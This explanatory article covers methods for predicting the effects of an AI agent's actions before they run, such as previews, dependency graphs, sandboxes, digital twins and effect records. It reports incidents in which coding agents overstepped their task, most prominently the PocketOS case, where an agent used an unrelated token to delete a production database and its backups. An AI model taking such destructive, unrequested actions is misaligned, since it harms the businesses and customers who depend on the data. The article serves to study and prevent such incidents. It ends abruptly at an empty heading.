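# Predicting the consequences of an AI agent's action before it is carried out

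## AI agents that act, and the case for checking effects first

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that chooses and carries out steps in other software to reach a goal. Companies now let agents edit databases, send payments, change settings and deal with customers, and a change often takes effect before anyone has looked at it. Predicting a change's consequences means estimating, before it runs, how it will affect the system the agent is changing and the people and other systems that depend on it. Engineers, banks and AI researchers have older versions of this practice. An incident from April 2026 shows why agents have made it more urgent.

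### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small American company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, which the rental firms were using, along with its backups. The agent did this in nine seconds with a single request to Railway, the company that hosted the data.

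Most of the detail comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a post that PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published the following day. By his account, the agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, which PocketOS used for testing. It ran into a credential that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which is roughly a virtual disk. To do that it needed an API token, a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password, and it found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could also be used to delete volumes.

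Railway confirms the mechanical part of this. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, wrote for the company that the request carried a valid token and that Railway's interface honoured it as it would a command from an engineer or a deployment script. Why the agent sent the request is much less certain. Crane asked it afterwards, and the "confession" it produced has become the standard story. Futurism cautioned that an account resting on an AI's diagnosis of itself is not wholly reliable. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) adds that the agent misread an instruction to clean up unused resources, but Crane's post contains no such instruction. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim*, *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026)

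 grades the evidence for insurance purposes, and would grade it higher had PocketOS kept matching records of the prompts, tool calls, credentials and backups.

Reports also differ on how much data was recovered, mostly because they were written at different times. Thirty hours after the deletion, Crane had restored a three-month-old backup with large gaps, which is the stage The Indian Express' *'No warning, no confirmation'* describes. On 27 April Crane posted that Railway's chief executive had told him the data was recovered. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), which quotes the post, calls the restoration apparently full, and Abdelwahab wrote that the customer had all its data again. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* says only that Railway recovered "a more recent backup", and Information Age similarly reports that it recovered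 more recent data. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), from August, still states that the backups could not be recovered, which contradicts both Railway and Crane. PocketOS most likely got back most of its data, and perhaps all of it, within about three days, though only Railway states outright that all of it was recovered.

On the Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database but were still in the payment system, which kept billing them.

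Suppose a check had examined the request before Railway's servers ran it. To see the harm coming, it would have needed several facts:

- The volume held production data. In its later explanation the agent wrote that it had assumed the deletion would stay within staging, and had not looked at whether the two environments shared the volume.
- The backups were on the same volume. Railway's documentation had a line to this effect, which Crane had missed.
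- Deletion by this route was immediate. Railway's dashboard kept a deleted volume for 48 hours, but the interface for programs did not. (Railway has since added the same delay there.)
- Rental firms needed the data the next morning. That is a fact about PocketOS's customers, and nobody would look for it in a hosting company's manual.

None of this was in the command, which was valid and well formed. People make this mistake too. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer reports deleting the wrong production volume on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replied that the same call deletes immediately and permanently. A check that relied on that answer would have correctly predicted that PocketOS would lose access to its data that weekend, but it would have wrongly predicted that the loss was permanent, because Railway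 also kept off-site disaster copies.

### How often the surroundings decide the harm

*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) compares the PocketOS deletion with two similar ones. In July 2025 an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted SaaStr's production database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. In February 2026 a coding agent at DataTalks.Club, working from an out-of-date record of the cloud infrastructure, ran a command to tear it down, which deleted the production database and its automatic snapshots. Instructions to the agent did not prevent any of the three deletions. In each case the data survived in a layer that the agent could not reach.

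Three anecdotes are weak evidence of how often such incidents happen. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, gathered 253 public reports and found 199 incidents that met their criteria, 72 of which had caused harm in real use. An attacker was involved in only 10 of those 72. In the other 62, the agent was doing its assigned task and missed an ordinary hazard, such as a database that the test system shared with the live site. The proportions are rough because the sample leans towards incidents that people like to write about, but the gap between 10 and 62 is wide.

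The same researchers then rebuilt 96 incidents as 108 offline test cases, nearly all paired with a control version that lacked the feature blamed in the incident report. In their version of the Replit incident, a user reports a broken search function, the agent writes a fix, and the normal next step is to run the project's tests. In the hazardous version, those tests recreate a table in the live database, so running them wipes 1,206 production records. In the control, the same command runs the tests on a temporary database. Over all the test cases, five current models caused harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% of runs without it. Differences between test cases explained 75% of the variance in harm rates, and differences between models explained 2%.

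Would it have helped to tell the agent what was about to happen? Wang and colleagues tried this on the cases that each model got wrong most often, where harm occurred in 85% to 98% of runs. They attached a short note to every tool output, meaning every result that other software returned to the agent:

| Note attached to each tool output | Share of runs with harm, across five models |
|---|---|
| Neutral text of the same length | 83% to 98% |
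| The hazard, without its consequence | 58% to 82% |
| The hazard and its consequence | 1 run in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6; at most 62% for the others |

This is good evidence that a correct statement of consequences can change what an agent does, though the size of the effect varies widely between models. It is weaker evidence that a check would work in practice, because the researchers already knew what the danger was when they wrote the notes, and a real check would have to find it. The information needed to find it is sometimes already available. In 64 of 164 harmful runs by two of the models, a tool output had shown the hazard before the agent acted, but the agent's own text did not identify it as a hazard in any of the 164.

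### Agents, actions and permissions

Wang and colleagues call a program an agent when a language model inside it chooses which tools to use and then acts on the results. A tool here is any other software the model can operate, such as a mailbox, a command line or a payment service. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* contrasts agents with chatbots, which only converse. An agent can act on its own bad guess, for example by deleting a file, whereas a chatbot's guess stays on the screen until somebody acts on it.

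An action is one change that an agent proposes to make outside itself, such as a payment, a deletion or a new setting. The request that removed PocketOS's volume was an action, but reading a file or drafting a plan is not, because neither changes anything outside the agent. In *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong*, a short essay from Columbia University's engineering school, Kostis Kaffes points out that people cannot always undo such changes and may need hours or days to notice a bad one.

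A permission is what another system will let the agent do. Software usually enforces permissions through credentials such as PocketOS's token. Railway's tokens can cover a whole account, one workspace or a single project, and this one covered the whole account. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to narrow a token. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Either way, the permission applied to a kind of operation, so a token that lets its holder delete an empty volume also lets them delete one that a business depends on.

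### Three questions about a proposed action

People often use the word "safe" without separating three questions about an agent's action: whether the agent is allowed to take it, whether it matches what the user asked for, and what it will cause. An action can be acceptable in one of these respects but not another. Predicting consequences is an attempt to answer the third question.

At PocketOS, the token permitted the deletion, but nobody had asked for it, and it caused a great deal of damage. Checking the action against the user's request might have been enough to catch it. The rebuilt Replit case is harder because the agent had permission to run the tests, and running them was a sensible part of the user's task. Only the effects distinguish the harmless run from the one that destroys 1,206 records.

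Tighter permissions would have prevented the PocketOS deletion without any prediction, but they would have blocked useful work in another case. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes a team whose agents, during legitimate debugging, twice issued commands to delete tables in production systems. Both were scratch tables that a developer had just made and meant to rebuild, and a review found the deletions authorized and harmless. However, the team's controls could not have distinguished a scratch table from a critical one beforehand.

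The questions also differ in how far anyone can verify the answers. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that a judgement about what the user wanted is only ever an estimate, because nobody can observe the user's mind, before or after the action. But people can verify most effects once the action has run. For example, a system can predict whether a purchase will go over budget and later confirm it, and somebody can count the rows in a database. This makes it possible to measure how accurate a prediction was. However, when a check stops an action, nobody finds out whether the predicted harm would have happened.

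Predicting an action's effects can also help settle what the user wanted. *Before Acting, Change the State* (2026) presents Veer, a system that examines the proposed actions of web-browsing agents on deceptive pages. Veer first predicts what the action would commit the user to, recording the state before and after, the cause, the evidence and whether the result is reversible. It then compares that outcome with what the task authorized. If there is too little evidence, Veer gathers more before allowing the action. Predicting the effects first makes sense because an action such as "delete this volume" is hard to compare with a user's wishes until someone knows what the volume holds.

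### Older practices

Checking effects first is much older than AI agents. In software operations, engineers have long submitted risky changes to colleagues for review, and many of their tools offer a dry run, which lists what a command would alter without altering it. Railway's dashboard also collects changes into a batch and shows the user the differences before anything takes effect. Banks run stress tests to estimate their losses in an imagined recession or market crash, and after the 2008 financial crisis, regulators in the United States and Europe began requiring large banks to run them regularly. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error, planning with a model means trying actions on a learned imitation of the environment before choosing one. Richard Sutton's Dyna system did this around 1990. Kaffes recommends that today's agents do something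 similar and test dozens of actions in isolated simulations before taking one. A colleague reviewing a list of changes might also know relevant facts that aren't on it, such as that the customers open on Saturdays. An agent that sends its request straight to a programming interface bypasses that colleague, so the knowledge has to come from a consequence model, which is whatever people use to estimate an action's effects before it runs, from a map of dependencies to a trained model.

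## What a consequence model has to cover

A consequence model estimates the difference between two futures, one in which the agent takes the action and one in which it does not. The future without the action is the baseline. In symbols, the model has to estimate

E[Y | do(action)] − E[Y | do(nothing)]

Here Y is an outcome somebody cares about over a stated period, such as a bank's fraud losses next month. E is the average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability.

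Suppose a bank handles 1 million card payments a day, and its AI agent proposes a stricter rule for refusing payments that look fraudulent. The agent expects that each day the rule will stop 200 more frauds of $150 each and block 2,000 more legitimate payments of $50 each. Both forecasts are already differences from what the present rule would stop or block on the same days.

The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for cause and effect. It means that somebody makes the action happen, whatever the circumstances, which is different from looking up past cases where it happened. Banks tend to tighten their rules when fraud is rising, so past days under strict rules may show more fraud than days under loose ones. A model that only compared the two could wrongly predict that strict rules increase fraud. Comparing the week before a change with the week after has a similar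 weakness, since fraud might have risen or fallen that week anyway.

### Choosing the baseline

A consequence model also has to define what "doing nothing" means. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines the baseline for a whole agent as what happens if nobody deploys it, and considers the agent harmful if it does worse than that. Much of the theory the paper discusses instead compares an agent with the best possible performance, which can't distinguish a disappointing agent from a harmful one. The paper's baseline includes what people would go on doing anyway. If the bank turns down the new rule, its analysts will still adjust the old one, and fraudsters will still look for gaps.

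Inaction can have large effects. Each day the bank spends reviewing the proposed rule, 200 frauds get through that the rule would have stopped. At PocketOS, by contrast, leaving the mismatched credential alone would only have stalled a job in a test environment. Waiting is a separate option from doing nothing. The bank could adopt the rule today, run a trial first and adopt it in a month, or leave things as they are, and how good adopting it today looks depends on which alternative it is compared with.

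*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) uses a different baseline to price insurance. Chen proposes pricing each action before it runs, as the risk of loss with the action minus the risk of loss under a "safe default". The default is the least committing step that keeps the same intent, such as saving a draft instead of sending an email, or logging a proposed deletion instead of carrying it out. The contract fixes the default in advance, because an operator who could choose it afterwards would pick the one that gave the lowest price. Chen also has to fix how the agent behaves after the action, and acknowledges that the price depends on both choices. The price never falls below zero, so it would not show the gain from a fraud rule that reduced losses overall. That may suit an insurer, but a bank needs to know the gain when deciding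 whether to adopt the rule.

Nobody ever observes both what happens after an action and what would have happened without it. Simulation comes closest. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, starts its alternative branches from the same history and the same snapshot of the environment, and changes only the intervention. Even a perfect estimate of average effects is incomplete, because two models can agree on the average effect of every action and still disagree about individual cases, as *WhatIf* (2026), a paper on robots handling objects, points out. For instance, two fraud rules might block the same number of legitimate payments, so that switching between them has an average effect of zero, but the customers they block could be the same or completely different.

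### What the model needs to know

The model needs the current state of the system and the exact action, including its arguments (the values given with a command, such as the name of the volume to delete). It also needs information about what depends on the part the action changes and who the result will affect.

A general description of a tool is a poor substitute for the arguments of a particular call. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool's provider label it as read-only, destructive, idempotent (running it twice does no more than running it once) or open-world (it deals with outside systems). *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that these labels are advisory under the specification. Like PocketOS's token, even an accurate label covers a kind of operation rather than a particular use of it.

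The command also doesn't show who it will affect. In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) rewrite recorded agent tasks, changing one feature at a time. In one task, a user asks the agent to shut down a computer at midnight. The computer is running video-editing software in the original version and an intensive-care monitor in the rewritten one.

Missing information about the present state is dangerous because a model can treat it as favorable. *DNative-Twin* (Pang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which studies how to reconstruct an agent's decisions afterwards, compares two purchase requests that both end in approval. In one, the agent reads a current alert about the supplier and gets an answer from the budget system. In the other, the alert is out of date and the budget system never answers. The paper's record of the state therefore covers the versions of the information used, the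 rules and authority in force, the condition of each tool, the people and agents involved, and any outcomes, marking results that cannot be observed yet as "pending".

They then planted faults in test decisions. A detector that used only a graph of the recorded steps classed all 40 cases of an unobserved tool timeout as benign. In another test, the right answer in 90 cases was "unresolved". The detector recognized 60 of these when it was also given the conditions of each run, and all 90 when the results of verification checks were added. Because the faults were artificial, these rates may not hold in live systems. But a consequence model that relied only on recorded steps would have approved the PocketOS deletion, since nothing in the command itself indicated danger.

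### The record for each effect

One action usually has several effects, and they differ too much to share a single entry. Each needs its own record. Here is one for the legitimate payments that the bank's new rule would block:

| Field | What it holds | Entry for the blocked payments |
|---|---|---|
| Bearer | Who gains or loses | The cardholder and the shop; the bank mostly indirectly |
| Size and unit | How much, in something that people can later count | 2,000 more payments a day, of $50 each |
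| Probability | How likely the effect is | Almost certain that some extra payments fail; 2,000 is the expected number |
| Delay | Time from the action to the effect | None at the till; perhaps months before an annoyed customer leaves |
| Duration | How long the effect lasts | Blocks continue until the bank withdraws the rule; one shopper may lose a minute or a whole purchase |
| Reversibility | How fully, how fast and at what cost somebody can undo it | The bank can withdraw the rule quickly, but cannot bring back a missed purchase |
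| Chance of being noticed | Who would find out, and how | The cardholder notices at once; the bank may not, unless the cardholder calls |
| Confidence | How good the evidence for the other entries is | Fair for the number of blocks, if the agent tried the rule on past payments; poor for how many customers leave |

In the record for the 200 stopped frauds, the bearer is whoever would have lost the $150, which could be the bank, the shop or the cardholder. The bank can't observe prevented frauds directly, so it would have to infer the benefit from its totals. Confidence should also fall as the forecast reaches further ahead, because fraudsters adapt.

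Probability and confidence are different, though people often confuse them. A forecaster can give a 50% chance because a coin is fair or because they have no idea, and only in the second case should they gather more evidence. The grading instructions in *Agent Meltdowns* (2026), which are for reviewing what agents have already done, keep confidence separate from severity. But the top severity grade covers harm that is severe, irreversible or broad, so a small permanent loss and a large temporary one could get the same grade.

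Reversibility has at least two meanings. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) counts an action as reversible if the environment offers an operation that restores the earlier state. The fraud rule is reversible by that test because the bank can switch the old rule back on. Chen instead defines an action as irreversible if it might cause a loss at least δ larger than the safe default would, and no later course of action could close that gap by more than some amount η, smaller than δ. Blocked payments are irreversible under this definition if a shopper has missed a purchase and the bank cannot fully make up for it. Chen's definition is better for predicting harm, because restoring a system does not always undo the losses of people who depended on it.

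A consequence model should treat reversibility separately from the size of a loss, rather than, for example, halving a loss that somebody could half undo. *CASEL* (2026), a method for deciding how an agent should proceed, multiplies probability by consequence and separately classifies actions as read-only, reversible, compensable or irreversible. That class determines which ways of proceeding are available, such as a trial in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the system) or a request for approval.

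### Five kinds of effect

A list of the kinds of effects helps people filling in a blank record know what to look for. Immediate effects are changes that the action itself makes in the system it touches. Downstream effects follow later or elsewhere because of an immediate effect.

- Operational effects change how well a service or a piece of work runs. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology and media regulator, gives the case of an agent that invents an inventory figure, so that later steps order too much stock or too little.
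- Financial effects change what somebody earns, pays or owes. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) warns that agents which plan in loops and call tools repeatedly can run up unintended costs.
- Security effects change who could misuse a system, and how easily. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which cyber security agencies from four other countries co-wrote, imagines an agent whose job is to maximize uptime and which disables security updates to avoid restarts.
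- Customer effects change what people who rely on a firm experience, and what they do next. The failed car pick-ups after the PocketOS deletion are an example.
- Systemic effects fall on a market, network or shared service, and arise from many actors together, so that no single actor's action explains them. In one of IMDA's examples, pricing agents at different companies watch each other's prices and settle on higher ones, though nobody has told them to collude.

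The fraud rule could have effects of every kind. Blocked customers would phone the bank and lengthen its call queue. The bank would save some money on fraud and lose some on missed payments. Fraudsters would look for a way around the rule, and some customers would switch to another card. If many banks adopted similar rules, the same people might find their cards refused everywhere.

### Counting each harm once

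The five kinds are good for finding effects but bad for adding them up, because one effect often causes the next. An outage causes lost sales, which can lead to lost customers.

Suppose an online shop goes down for an hour in which it would have sold $10,000 of goods. The operations team values the lost hour at $10,000. The finance team records $10,000 in lost sales. The customer team counts the shoppers who gave up and values them at what they would have spent, which is also $10,000. The three figures add up to $30,000, but the shop missed only $10,000 in sales. If some shoppers come back the next day, the true figure is lower. If others never return, the shop also loses their purchases in later months, which none of the teams counted.

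To avoid double counting, a consequence model should follow the chain to whoever finally gains or loses, and put a value only on those gains and losses. The outage stays in the model because it is used to predict the lost sales, but it has its own cost only for expenses not counted elsewhere, such as the engineers' overtime. The bearer field helps prevent double counting when a loss moves from one party to another. If the bank refunds a cardholder for a $150 fraud, the bank bears the loss instead of the cardholder, and counting it for both would double it.

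Chains of consequences also affect the chance of a very large loss. Expected losses can be added together even when they share a cause, as long as each is counted once. But a model that treats the outage, the lost sales and the departing customers as independent events will greatly underestimate the chance that all three happen together.

One kind of consequence can lead to any other. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, a small flaw makes a group of agents keep replanning and passing tasks to each other until they strain the system. Parts of it fail, and agents start accepting each other's invented outputs. One agent then picks a malicious or misconfigured tool, which allows access to sensitive data. Scoring the five kinds separately would show an operational problem and a security problem, but not that fixing the flaw would prevent both.

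A consequence model can also miss harm that an agent spreads over many small actions. If a check covers only payments over $1,000, ten payments of $900 will pass. Chen proposes charging each action for what it adds to a running total of exposure. The charge is Φ(E + ΔE) − Φ(E), where E is the exposure so far, ΔE is what the new action adds, and Φ converts exposure into a charge. When the charges for a series of actions are added, the middle terms cancel and leave only Φ(final exposure) − Φ(initial exposure), so splitting a payment does not reduce the total charge. This result holds only inside one boundary, such as one legal entity over a set period. An agent could get around it by routing payments through a second company, unless the contract treated the two companies as one.

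### What existing frameworks ask for

The World Economic Forum's report proposes a written profile that authorizes one agent deployment for one workflow. The profile includes a register of "consequential events", which are outputs with a significant legal, financial, security, safety, ethical, reputational or customer-facing impact. For each event, the organization records the action, why it matters, whether it is reversible, what checkpoint it must pass, who approves it and where to escalate problems. The register has no column for size, probability, delay, duration or confidence. These omissions fit the profile's purpose, which is to settle what an agent may do, but they leave the approver without an estimate of the consequences. A bank could fill in every column for "change a fraud rule" and still have no forecast of the 2,000 blocked payments.

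IMDA's framework comes closer because it treats impact and likelihood separately and covers changes that may be hard to reverse because they create an obligation, such as a contract. But most of its factors describe the agent's job in general, such as how much autonomy the agent has or whether it can reach sensitive data, so two actions by the same agent would score much the same on them even if one wiped a database.

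In one of IMDA's case studies, Dayos, an automation company, scored every type of internal IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether somebody could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent now handles about 60% of requests without an engineer and needs an engineer's approval for another 30%. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Access requests are in the automated group, where Dayos considers every action reversible. An administrator can withdraw a permission but cannot undo what the person has already read, so whether granting access is reversible depends on which data the request concerns.

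The Australian Signals Directorate sorts risks by where they come from: privileges, design and configuration, the agent's behaviour, the structure of the system, and unclear accountability. These categories help an engineer looking for causes, but none of them covers effects such as customers leaving. Much of the Directorate's practical advice doesn't depend on predicting an action's consequences, such as keeping agents to low-risk tasks, widening their access in phases, and limiting the blast radius, which is how much of a system an action could degrade if it goes wrong.

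The nearest match to the effect record comes from Shang and colleagues' test of 20 AI models. The test varied the intensity of the harm, how many people or things the action touches, how vulnerable they are, how much else depends on them, whether anyone can review the action before it takes effect, and whether anyone can restore what it changed. When the review was removed, 52.3% of the cases that had been safe became unsafe, which suggests that the models often did not become more careful when nobody would catch a mistake. HP's *Autonomous Predictive Execution Intelligence Architecture for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a design that would simulate each action on a synchronized copy of a company's systems and compute what would change, how the change would spread and whether it could be reversed.

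Nearly all of these include reversibility. Most strikingly, the Forum's register, IMDA's risk factors and the features that Shang and colleagues vary all omit how long an effect takes to appear and how long it lasts. They also omit confidence in the estimate. IMDA describes mistakes that spread from step to step, but its risk factors include no rule for counting the resulting harm only once.

### People outside the firm

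A firm has the least reason to count harm to people who are neither its customers nor its staff. When the bank blocks a legitimate payment, the shop, which may well use another bank, loses a sale. The drivers who could not collect their cars had no contract with PocketOS, let alone with Railway.

Some frameworks do include outsiders. The Forum's profile covers events that affect external parties, and *Agent Meltdowns* has a field for the affected party, with third parties and the public among the choices. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* grades an action partly on whether it reaches beyond the user's own files and accounts. But estimating an outsider's loss is much harder than naming the outsider, and leaving the shop's entry blank doesn't hurt anyone at the bank.

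The law can supply a reason to fill it in. *Article 27* of the European Union's AI Act requires certain high-risk AI systems to be assessed for their effects on people's fundamental rights before deployment. Lawmakers kept this duty when they amended the Act in 2026, according to EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026). EDRi, a digital rights group, worries that organizations will rely on their existing data protection assessments and so consider little beyond privacy. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for obligations on systems that the Act lists as high-risk by use. The list includes AI that judges whether people are creditworthy, but Leaseurope, the leasing industry's European federation, points out that this entry excludes AI that detects financial fraud, so it would not cover the bank's agent. Even where the duty applies, the assessment concerns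 a whole system before its deployment, and a rule that the agent proposes a year later would not automatically get its own assessment.

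## Operational effects: dependency maps, dry runs and replicas

Engineers have better tools for predicting operational effects than for any other kind, mostly because software systems are much easier to inspect and copy than customers or markets. A preview, or dry run, takes the least effort. Following the links between services takes more, since somebody has to map them first. Running the action on a copy of the system usually takes more still, and the most demanding method is to maintain a replica that stays in step with the live system and replays recent traffic. Methods that take more effort generally reveal effects further from the command itself, but no method can predict an effect on something it leaves out.

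### Previews

Terraform is a widely used program that sets up cloud infrastructure from configuration files. Its preview command, documented in HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, reads the current state of the real systems, compares it with the configuration, and lists the changes that would make the two match. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers a similar preview called a change set. An engineer submits an edited template, a file describing a group of resources, and gets a list of what the update would add, modify or delete.

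Previews are good at catching unintended deletions and replacements but less good at predicting whether the change will work. AWS's *Update CloudFormation stacks using change sets* states that a change set does not guarantee a successful update. AWS checks for common problems such as syntax errors, name conflicts and quota limits, but some failures depend on conditions that arise only when the update runs. AWS's *View a change set for a CloudFormation stack* notes that the detailed property comparison does not always resolve references to resources in other groups. Those references are often where one team's change affects another team.

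Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, measured how often templates fail to deploy after passing a check of their text alone. Of the AWS templates that AI models wrote with correct syntax, 42.7% failed. The models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones probably do better. Many templates that the researchers collected from AWS's documentation and public code repositories for their test set also failed. Of the 465 that passed the syntax check, only 200 deployed successfully in a trial. Some of the others only lacked a parameter value or a resource from elsewhere. A change set would have caught some of the failures in both groups, because it also checks the live account.

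A preview can also go out of date. HashiCorp warns that if somebody else changes the system after the plan is made, the effect may differ from the plan, and recommends checking the plan again just before applying it. The risk is smaller for an agent that runs the command seconds after the preview than for a team that waits days for approval.

The bank's agent could also have got its forecasts by testing its fraud rule on past payments. When a business drafts a rule with the payments company Stripe, Stripe finds the business's past payments that match the rule and counts how many led to disputes, refunds, blocks or ordinary sales. A looser rule would be harder to preview, because nobody knows which of the payments blocked by the old rule were fraudulent. Checkout.com, another payments company, estimates in *Upgrade to Pro* that replaying past payments usually takes minutes, while shadow testing,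 in which a new rule scores live payments without acting on them, takes between 24 hours and three months. Neither method shows what customers do after their payments are blocked.

### Dependency graphs

A dependency graph maps which services, data and processes rely on which others. To use one as a consequence model, an engineer starts at the part that the action changes, finds everything that relies on it directly, then everything that relies on those things, and so on, with each step called a hop. The result is a list of what the action could disturb. The list will usually be too long, because some services on it may keep working normally, such as those that keep their own copy of the data.

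The AWS outage in October 2025 illustrates how a dependency graph can help predict which services a failure may affect, but not the hidden defect that causes it. InfoQ (2025) reports that a defect in the system managing network addresses for DynamoDB, an AWS database, made the database unreachable. This disrupted other services that rely on DynamoDB, including the one that launches new virtual servers. Anyone tracing the graph from DynamoDB could have identified that service as at risk beforehand.

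The graph would not have shown how long the disruption would last. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* dates the end of the database errors to 2:40 a.m. Some load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, began having connection errors at 5:30 a.m., almost three hours after the database had recovered, and these continued until 2:09 p.m. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* puts the further disruption to virtual servers at 12 hours. The graph would not have exposed the defect either. The defect was a race condition, in which the result depended on which of two processes finished first, and a dependency map contains no information about timing.

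The map itself is hard to make. Many modern applications consist of microservices, which are small programs that call one another. *Causality and Decision-making* (2025) points out that the links between them change while the software runs and often aren't listed in any configuration file. One solution is to watch the traffic, and *Zero-Instrumentation Dependency Discovery for Guided Microservice Migration Using eBPF* (2026) presents a tool that records which programs open connections to which others. In three minutes, the tool recovered a test system's 20 services and the 32 links between them. The most heavily used service had six direct callers, so a mistake there could directly affect six other services.

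This is a fairly easy test, as the paper acknowledges. The researchers had built the system and already knew its links, and they sent traffic along most of them at nearly the same rate. The test provides no evidence about links that carry traffic only occasionally, which matter a lot for predicting accidents. For example, three minutes of observation will almost certainly miss a payroll job that runs once a month, and if an agent deletes a table the job needs, no harm will be visible until payday.

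A map of network connections also leaves out links that run through people or physical equipment. The bank's fraud rule affects its call centre because blocked customers phone in, which involves no connection between programs. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) describes how computing in data centres determines heat, which determines cooling and therefore water use, so a decision about computing can be limited by a water permit. Somebody has to add links like these to the map by hand.

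### Sandboxes

A sandbox run executes the exact command on a copy of the system and shows the state of the copy afterwards, along with any error messages. In the rebuilt Replit incident, running the tests on a full copy and counting the rows before and after would have revealed the deletion.

Copying used to be the most resource-intensive step. Copy-on-write makes it much faster and uses far less storage, because the copy shares all its data with the original and a piece is duplicated only when something changes it. In *CUA-Sandbox* (2026), copying a 3.6-gigabyte shopping site took 5.5 seconds without the technique and 0.07 seconds with it, and the extra storage fell from 3.67 gigabytes to about 0.1 megabytes.

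Agents may need many copies, though. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that at Neon, a database company, agents created 20 times as many branches (separate working copies of a database) as people did, and rolled back changes 50 times as often. In *Agentic Data Environments*, Ang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested five database systems on the repeated copying, changing and comparing that an agent does when it explores alternatives, and none completed the benchmark. Neon completed 3% of one 1,000-step run before it reached its limit on simultaneous branches. This is an obstacle to the many trial runs that Kaffes, a co-author of the paper, recommends, but it matters much less for checking a single proposed action, which needs only one or two copies.

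Deciding what to copy is harder. Ang and colleagues give the example of an agent working in a Python session connected to a database. If the sandbox copies only the database, the session still holds details of the old one. If it copies only the session, trial changes go into the shared database. A correct copy has to include everything the running work depends on, such as open files and data in memory, so making one requires its own small dependency graph. Their prototype took 1.46 seconds to save a gigabyte of memory and files, compared with 8.84 seconds for an existing tool.

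Outside services are a bigger gap. A company can't copy its payment processor or its customers' email accounts, so a sandbox has to replay recorded responses or use a model of how the service would respond. Stripe's sandbox supplies artificial cards with preset levels of fraud risk. The bank could use something like it to confirm that the new rule blocks a high-risk card, but not to learn how many real customers would look high-risk. A sandbox is also safe only if it is separate from the live system, and PocketOS's staging environment was not separate.

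### Digital twins

A digital twin is a replica that is kept up to date with a real system and simulates changes to it. Its inputs include the system's layout, current settings and recent traffic measurements. It can therefore estimate how slow each service would become and how many requests would fail, which a sandbox without realistic traffic cannot do. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a design for cyber defence, uses a digital twin to catch commands that would cut off the only working DNS server, which computers use to look up one another's addresses.

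In *Aether*, Auge, Betts and colleagues (2026) tested a digital twin for computer networks that they had developed at Cisco and the Swiss telecoms company Swisscom. AI agents read a proposed change, write tests for it and run them on the twin. If any test fails, the system blocks the change. In eight invented scenarios, Aether blocked 94% of the faulty changes, and 64% of the changes it blocked were faulty.

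That second figure depends heavily on the share of changes that were faulty. Each scenario had one faulty change and one sound one, so the results imply that Aether also blocked about half of the sound changes. If only one proposed change in 20 were faulty, which is probably closer to ordinary work, fewer than one in ten of the blocked changes would be faulty, and engineers might stop reading the warnings. The agents ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. In tests on past incidents, most false alarms came from an agent writing bad queries or misreading the results, so a current model would probably raise fewer.

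Those tests used two real mistakes from a large internet provider, which the researchers reproduced on a laboratory network of 25 routers. In one, engineers had moved a summarized address, which stands for a group of destinations, to a new router that lacked routes to them. Half of the traffic flows went to the new router and were lost, while the rest arrived normally, so a generic connection test would have passed about half the time. Aether's agents used the purpose of the change to write tests for the specific routes that should and should not have appeared. Aether caught both mistakes in every run, taking six to seven minutes, with a precision of 57% on one and 90% on the other. These are good results, but they cover only two incidents, and the provider already knew that both changes had caused trouble.

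Twins can also be inaccurate. Auge and colleagues describe a trade-off between fidelity and scale. Mathematical models can cover a very large network but leave out traffic, whereas physical replicas are the most faithful but cover the least. A high pass rate inside a simulation does not show that the simulation is accurate. *From Human Intent to Strategy Decisions* (2026) reports that 97.5% of instrument placements in a simulated hospital supply department passed their checks, and explains that only comparison with physical behaviour could show how often a placement that passes would fail in reality. The paper adds that several later checks may all miss the same error if they use results from the same biased simulation. A company that runs safety, cost and performance checks on one twin is therefore less protected than it seems.

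*Adversarial Network Imagination* (Sriram, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to select which failures to simulate on a digital twin of a telecoms network. The model generates chains of failures that a dependency graph permits, such as a cut cable followed by an overloaded router. The researchers found that removing the graph made the scenarios much less realistic, though their results are mostly qualitative.

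### GuardedAct

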